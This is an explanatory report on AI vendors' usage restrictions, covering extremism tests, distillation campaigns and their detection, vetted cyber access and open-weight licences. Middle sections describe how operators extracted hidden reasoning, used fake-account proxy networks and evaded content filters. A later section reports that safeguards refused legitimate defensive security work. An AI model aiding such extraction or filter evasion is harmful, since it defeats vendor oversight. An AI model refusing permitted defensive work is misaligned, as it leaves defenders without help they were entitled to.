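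A better test would give some volunteers a chatbot and others only a search engine, then have experts compare their plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of this kind on biological attacks in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The volunteers used 2023 models, which were far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about the risk today.

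Such a trial still wouldn't measure the effect of encouragement, which seems to have mattered to Soelberg and Chail. Hadley argues that small nudges, such as easing a doubt or taking the user's project seriously, add up over a long conversation. His own benchmark can't test this because it uses single questions. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against extremist content online, and Digital Public Square are developing a test of whole conversations, which might be able to measure this effect.

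The tests also cover only the model's answer. A vendor might let an answer through but flag the account, then ban the user or call the police. OpenAI did ban Van Rootselaar, and a test that counted only refusals would not have captured that. But such measures can come too late. At Florida State, a reviewer would have had only minutes to act on the gunman's alleged last question.

### How much AI changes terrorism

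Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make a fairly modest difference. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that it helps terrorists work more efficiently but does not transform what they do. They note that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple tools that are easy to get. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that extremists will rely on commercial models and widely available tools.

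Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it makes open-weight models more worrying. A small model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap, easy to use and beyond any vendor's control. The largest models need far more computing power than an individual has at home, as Hadley acknowledges, so an attacker would need someone else to run one. Hadley warns that a company in a permissive country could offer this service.

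The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much more the largest models help an attacker than small ones do. The difference may be slight for a shooting or a stabbing, which requires little technical help, but it could be large for a chemical weapon. Vendors' monitoring of hosted models is probably most useful against chemical attacks, as long as nobody offers a similarly capable model with its safeguards removed.

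### What vendors' rules say about extremism

By the end of 2025, most large vendors had published policies that forbade violent extremism in similar terms. Anthropic banned inciting, facilitating or promoting it, and giving material support to the groups involved. Google banned content that facilitates extremism or terrorism, but reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. OpenAI banned using its models for terrorism or violence. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models banned using them for terrorism. xAI's much shorter policy had a general ban on seriously harming human life but no separate rule on extremism.

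Extremists also use AI to raise and move money. A briefing by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compares how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI restrict help with terrorist financing (republished by the Republic of Agora, 2026).

A policy's wording seems to be a poor guide to what a model will do. Claude and Gemini had similar rules on extremism, but only Claude mostly refused CCDH's testers. In Klyman's 2024 count, Anthropic had more than ten times as many restrictions as the Technology Innovation Institute, yet their models were the two safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test. The institute's Falcon3 models are small, so part of their good result may be because they can give an attacker less help. But training probably matters more than the length of the policy, since refusals come from how the vendor trained the model.

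### OpenAI's new limits in 2026

OpenAI changed how it handles violence twice in the second half of 2026. In July it introduced alerts that tell parents when their teenager has been banned, as Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). It is also working on alerts for paused accounts. The new alerts don't resolve either of Florida's complaints from June, which were that teenagers don't have to link their accounts to a parent's and that parents can't ask to see what their children have told ChatGPT.

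On 30 October OpenAI announced broader limits, to begin within weeks. ChatGPT will share less about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if the facts are easy to find online. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, and it will avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Constantin reported that OpenAI told users these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

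The limit on comparisons might well have covered the question that the Florida State gunman allegedly asked about national attention. The user's reason makes no difference, so claiming to be a researcher shouldn't help. Journalists, criminologists and teachers will have to look elsewhere for details they have good reasons to want. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

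OpenAI argues in court that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, but it will withhold some public facts in its product. These positions are compatible because a company can do more than the law requires, but plaintiffs may ask why OpenAI didn't introduce the limits earlier.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account temporarily. A pause harms a wrongly flagged novelist much less than a ban would, so OpenAI can use it on weaker evidence. The benefit is less certain when the user is planning an attack, because ending the conversation stops ChatGPT from helping or encouraging him but also removes the chance to talk him out of it.

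When someone's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information they could misuse. OpenAI doesn't define those signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to everyone it believes is under 18, including those who show no sign of violent intent. These users will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions look harmless.

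These rules depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. It estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and it hasn't published how often it is wrong. A teenager mistaken for an adult would miss the extra protection, while an adult hunter mistaken for a teenager would have to prove his age to Persona, an outside verification company, before getting full answers about his rifle.

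## Bans on rival developers, resellers and customers in some countries

Vendors also ban customers who threaten their business. A company that trains a competing model on Claude's answers may never ask about weapons, and someone who resells spare ChatGPT seats probably won't either. Anthropic and OpenAI say that acting against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also protects national security. But their rules protect them from competitors too, so some of the rules may not depend on the security reason.

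### Four common restrictions

Like OpenAI, which bans training substitute models, Anthropic forbids customers to train a competing system without its permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Vendors also forbid customers to share an account or resell access to it. They price a subscription for one person, so ten people who share one get a large discount. Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to a September 2026 advisory on distillation from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. Reselling also keeps the vendor from knowing who is sending the requests.

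Many vendors refuse to serve certain countries. Anthropic's list of unsupported countries includes China, Russia and Iran.

Some vendors also limit flat-rate subscriptions to their own apps. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking OpenCode, an independent coding tool, from logging in with customers' Claude subscriptions, and in April it made subscribers pay extra to use OpenClaw. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and runs an agent every night that would cost $50 at API prices uses $1,500 worth of the service in 30 nights. The vendor has an obvious financial reason to stop her. Safety doesn't explain the limit, because she can send the same requests from the same tool if she pays API prices.

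### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its small model to fix software bugs as well as Claude does. It collects 100,000 broken programs, asks Claude to repair each one and saves the answers. It runs the repaired programs and throws away any that still fail. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers token by token.

For each token that Claude, the "teacher", wrote, the student's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave that token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this penalty, which is about 2.3 when p is 10% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The developer can also have the student write several answers, ask Claude to grade them, and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

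Distillation is legal, and vendors routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It can also be done on a small scale. AsiaOne reported that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Rival developers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

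Claude's API returns a reference to the model's hidden reasoning so that Claude can continue from it in the next request. Anthropic said in September 2026 that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning text in new sessions.

### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Chinese companies had been accessing Claude through subsidiaries registered in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation controlled by companies in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The rule covers direct or indirect ownership of more than 50%, so a Singapore software firm with a majority owner in Beijing lost access even for routine tasks such as invoicing.

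Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives both security and competitive reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and their subsidiaries might build applications that end up serving the military. Subsidiaries might also distil Claude and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

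Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That is some evidence that Anthropic's security concerns were sincere. But several of the excluded companies were building rival models, and a vendor might give up sales now to face weaker competitors later.

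Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reports that OpenAI and Google supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although the Pentagon accuses all three parent companies of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI says it allows companies with Chinese owners to use its products in places where it can monitor them for distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it told the US government.

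OpenAI's approach doesn't ban the Singapore firm with the invoices, but it relies on OpenAI catching the customers who misuse its models. Monitoring also doesn't address Anthropic's worry that a Chinese parent company might have to hand over data.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access from proxy services that run large networks of fake accounts. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

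By September, Anthropic had linked further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given figures for five of them. The daily averages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's totals, assuming full months where it gave months but no exact dates.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
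| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign took place months after the ownership rule came into force, so the rule didn't end access, though it may have made it more expensive. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

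Some developers collected Claude's answers to questions they hadn't written themselves. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed those customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

### Telling distillation from heavy use

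The number of requests from each account is often a poor way to spot banned customers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which an office worker could easily match. Moonshot spread its forwarded requests over 5,380 accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests a day each.

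At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about one request every 100 seconds, day and night. That is more than any person would type, but an honest customer's coding agent might send as many.

Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Anthropic also compares internet addresses and looks for prompts that recur tens of thousands of times with small variations, all aimed at one skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax's accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The three US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

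Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A software company with 300 developers may pay with one card, connect from one office address and use a tool that adds the same instructions to every request. Unlike a proxy network, it has no reason to disguise its developers as unrelated customers. Hidden links between accounts, repeated prompts and attempts to extract the model's reasoning are much stronger evidence together than any one sign alone.

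The agencies also advise vendors to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This seems a bad idea when the vendor is unsure whether a customer is distilling, because an innocent customer might unknowingly put deliberately worse code into a product. A customer banned by mistake at least knows about it and can appeal.

### Disputed evidence

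None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In July, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by the first week of July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, but didn't break the company's encryption. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence.

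Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail, saying for example that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. The government advisory supports the general accusation, though some of its details are odd. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence.

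Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Zhipu's next flagship model is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. That suggests distillation mattered, but Zhipu still released a smaller model in November.

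### New measures in autumn 2026

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes similar defences. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether a model is leaking its reasoning into the commands it sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the attacks, so a new method might succeed more often. OpenAI also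 says it bans whole networks of accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week.

机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that around 2 November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card. Within a week, users were complaining that their accounts had suddenly been closed. Many had shared seats or resold access, but some said they had done neither. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified complaints from people who said they received no email and lost years of saved chats. The timing suggests a campaign against resale, but nobody has confirmed that.

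Customers who keep their accounts also lose access to the model's full reasoning and see only a summary. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. A summary may be enough to follow a simple task, but it could leave out the step where an agent decided to delete a database.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over the sale of access to its hosted models. It alleged that they stole API keys from paying customers and built software that let other people use those keys to generate images on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The software also helped users get around content filters.

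The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group's customers had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

The lawsuit let Microsoft target the sellers' infrastructure, rather than the accounts of the customers they had stolen from, and gather evidence about who the sellers were. However, Microsoft sued about five months after it discovered the activity in July 2024, and an American court has little direct power over a defendant in Iran. Microsoft also had a simpler case than a vendor suing over distillation would have, because stealing keys is illegal whatever the thief does with the model's answers.

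### Security and competition

A vendor whose model could only write recipes would still want to stop rivals from copying it cheaply and stop ten cooks from sharing a subscription, so commercial reasons are enough to explain the rules against copying and sharing. But that vendor would probably be willing to sell to a Chinese-owned restaurant chain, so the ownership rule depends much more on the security reason.

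Resale creates a security problem. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, and disguised their location. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

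The security argument against distillation is that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It also says Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to models it considered less protected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, but they are plausible, since the student's developer decides whether to train it to refuse dangerous requests.

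This safety argument supports stopping developers who would release a dangerous model without safeguards, but not banning every competitor. A rule written only for safety could let a French company distil Claude if it tested its model and kept equivalent protections. Anthropic could permit that under its terms, but doing so would help a rival.

Critics also question whether vendors are entitled to such control. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that clauses against competing models may be hard to enforce, partly because vendors may not own a copyright in their models' output. Even an unenforceable clause could deter a small American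 or European developer that can't afford a lawsuit. Such a developer is also much less likely than Alibaba to open 25,000 fake accounts, so the clause may restrain law-abiding rivals more than the companies that vendors cite to justify it.

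## Limits on help with hacking, in hosted and open-weight models

Rules on hacking help have a weakness similar to that of clauses against rival developers, which mostly restrain people who obey them. A security engineer has to show that someone could exploit a flaw in her company's software to prove that it is dangerous. A thief wants the same demonstration, and the vendor can rarely tell from the wording of a request which of them is asking.

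OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use vetted access: they check who a customer is and what the work is for, then relax their safeguards for that customer. The hospital trainer who lost her account over thirty fake emails had to send her letter after the ban, whereas under vetted access the vendor reads such a letter before relaxing its safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this, because it doesn't control who uses the copies. It can attach a licence or remove some of the model's knowledge before release.

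### What vetting unlocks at OpenAI

OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

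Blue relaxes the automated screening of requests to the models it supports, which helps with work such as analysing malware or checking a patch. The models still refuse the most sensitive requests because of their training. Red customers can send those requests to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI compared the levels of access using requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model, which customers can use without vetting, completed 1.5% of the requests, and the same model under Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers can use, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defence because it contains only the hardest kind of request.

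Blue customers also face more restrictions on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer is approved for Red, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from the older GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra. Anthropic does let individuals who pass its vetting use its Mythos models with relaxed safeguards for defensive work.

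### Who can apply and what they must show

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Security assessments, vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | No default limit on users |
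| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the checks for each of its tiers. An individual shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, client reference or statement of work. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access.

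These checks show who the applicant is and, for the higher tiers, whether the team has done such work before. Both vendors keep monitoring customers because the checks can't show what anyone will do next. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also requires customers to let it retain their data, unless they have an exemption. OpenAI's terms require an organisation to pay any third party's claims against OpenAI that arise from misuse of the organisation's approved access, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. A five-person testing firm could reasonably be more hesitant than a large bank to accept this liability.

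Vetting also makes an account more valuable to steal. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Anthropic's customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, they would have needed a new one after seven days.

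Neither vendor lets approved customers freely pass their access on to others. OpenAI bans this under Daybreak and has a separate programme for partners who serve outside clients. Anthropic can approve a security firm to use Claude on a client's behalf, but not yet to sell a product that lets the client prompt the model. Without these limits, people the vendor knows nothing about could prompt the model through a firm that had passed the checks.

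### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale when it announced the model in April 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

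By October, Anthropic had included newer Mythos models in every tier of its verification programme. A freelance bug hunter could now apply under published criteria without working for one of Anthropic's chosen partners. This is fairer, and it brings in people who find many flaws in other companies' software. It also makes Anthropic rely more on its remaining safeguards and monitoring, because it knows much less about an individual applicant than about a large technology company.

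OpenAI treated its Astra model similarly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release after Astra showed hacking abilities in safety tests that the company classed as critical. In September, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary customers still get the model for everything else, but this approach works only if the safeguards can distinguish hacking from ordinary programming.

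Early access helps defenders find flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it. They also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, all in the core of a popular operating system. Maintainers have to repair each flaw, so early access is worth much less if they can't keep up.

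### Safeguards for cryptography research

Cryptography is harder to repair than a browser because a weakness may lie in the mathematics, which can take years to replace. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

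On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

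Usage policies normally bind customers, but the safeguards on internal models could also restrict the companies' own researchers. In the same statement, the companies defend testing, saying that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Academic cryptographers make such attempts, but the statement doesn't mention any exemption for those who have been vetted. Without one, independent researchers would find it harder to check the systems that everyone is about to adopt.

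The case for secrecy is strongest while people still depend on the weak systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Other organisations may take much longer, so a restriction meant to cover the transition could last for years.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that its screening can block legitimate defensive work. It also said that security researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered only to approved customers.

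In a first-hand account that OpenAI chose to publish, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. The newer model was also more skilled, so his account doesn't show how much of the earlier delay was due to refusals.

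Anthropic's approved customers can also be blocked. In September, its safeguards team wrote to a customer in the verification programme, in a letter that appears on the website of the software company Fintable. Anthropic (2026) told the customer to check that it was using the approved account and that the work fell within its approval. If so, the block might be a false positive, and the customer could send the details through a form for staff to review. Anthropic added that approval would never unlock ransomware development. Customers can therefore contest a mistaken block, but they have to notice it, rule out their own errors and make the case themselves.

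OpenAI says a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove Daybreak Blue from some individuals' accounts. It apologised and told them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. When an applicant fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also rejects anyone under 18, although some capable bug hunters are teenagers.

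Waiting for approval can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital's engineer finds unfamiliar malware on a Saturday night, and Claude blocks part of her analysis. She applies for Defense Access and gets it on Monday, within Anthropic's two-day target, but by then the malware may have locked the patient records. Hospitals therefore need to apply before an attack, but those with the smallest security teams are probably the least likely to know that.

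OpenAI and Anthropic don't say, in describing their programmes, what share of legitimate security work they block. The 1.5% completion rate doesn't measure that share, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult requests, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Licences for open-weight models

An open-weight developer can forbid hacking in its licence. Meta's policy for Llama, for example, bans using the models to create malicious code. But licence terms are unlikely to deter someone who already intends to commit a crime such as hacking a bank.

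Licences have not reliably stopped better-known users either. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build an intelligence-gathering tool. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but a lawsuit against the researchers would have had little chance of success.

A developer might also struggle to enforce its licence in a friendlier court. Henderson and Lemley, who doubted that vendors can enforce clauses against building competing models, argued in the same article that copyright largely doesn't cover a model's weights. If they are right, a user may not need the licence, and the developer would have to rely on a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. They also found no case of a developer seeking damages or a court order for a breach of such terms.

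Licences probably work best on companies with something to lose. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a restrictive licence. A large software company, unlike an anonymous hacker, has lawyers who will read that licence before the company builds a product on the model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot also tried to reduce the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the model's reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

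Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
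| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the version without the cuts. But an attacker may need only one working exploit, and can try more than three times.

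The model's hacking skill is more likely to come mostly from general programming than from material Moonshot's filter missed. A model that can follow how a large program handles memory, in order to repair it, can also find the program's flaws. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so K3's security knowledge presumably remained. Removing more material might have made the model worse at programming, and Moonshot was advertising a coding score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's.

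Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's own account, K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard loosens over time, because Moonshot can release a stronger model whenever OpenAI or Anthropic does. It also doesn't account for differences in safeguards. A closed model may be better at hacking, but its vendor can refuse a request, check an ID or ban an account.

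The cuts kept K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test, but they achieved little against an attacker who could download DeepSeek's model instead. Such cuts would matter more if every leading open-weight developer made them. China may push its developers toward making them. About a week before the release, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that help find flaws.

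### Whether restricted users move to open-weight models

If a hosted vendor refuses to help someone, they can switch to an open-weight model, and they lose less capability by switching as those models catch up. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

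One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, completed 11. The simulation has no staff trying to stop the intruder, so all these models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

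K3.1 Pro has since done much better. On three new simulations with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest one, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Even after Moonshot's cuts, anyone can now download a model that roughly matches an earlier member of the family Anthropic reserves for vetted customers.

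Vetted access to Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders a lead of about five months. A testing firm that waits two weeks for Red Team Access loses about a tenth of a lead that long. Anthropic says its reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

Attackers have good reasons to switch to open-weight models. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of these models, and the models were cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

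But few attackers could run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Holding them would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A company that hosts the model can monitor its customers and cut them off if it wants to.

Some serious attackers have stayed with hosted models. The criminals with the stolen key and the hacking group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage were still using them in the period up to August 2026, when capable open-weight models were already available. They may have found the hosted models better or more convenient. But Anthropic can catch only the attackers who stay, so its cases can't show how many have left.

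Defenders may also switch to open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines so that a client's confidential code never reaches a vendor. A penetration tester who is still waiting for Red Team Access has a good reason to try Kimi. If she switches to it, Anthropic will have lost a customer without making anyone safer.

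## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military used Claude. An ordinary customer who dislikes Anthropic's rules can switch to another model, but the government could also punish the company. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

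### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Pentagon officials had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work while Anthropic's usage limits were already in place.

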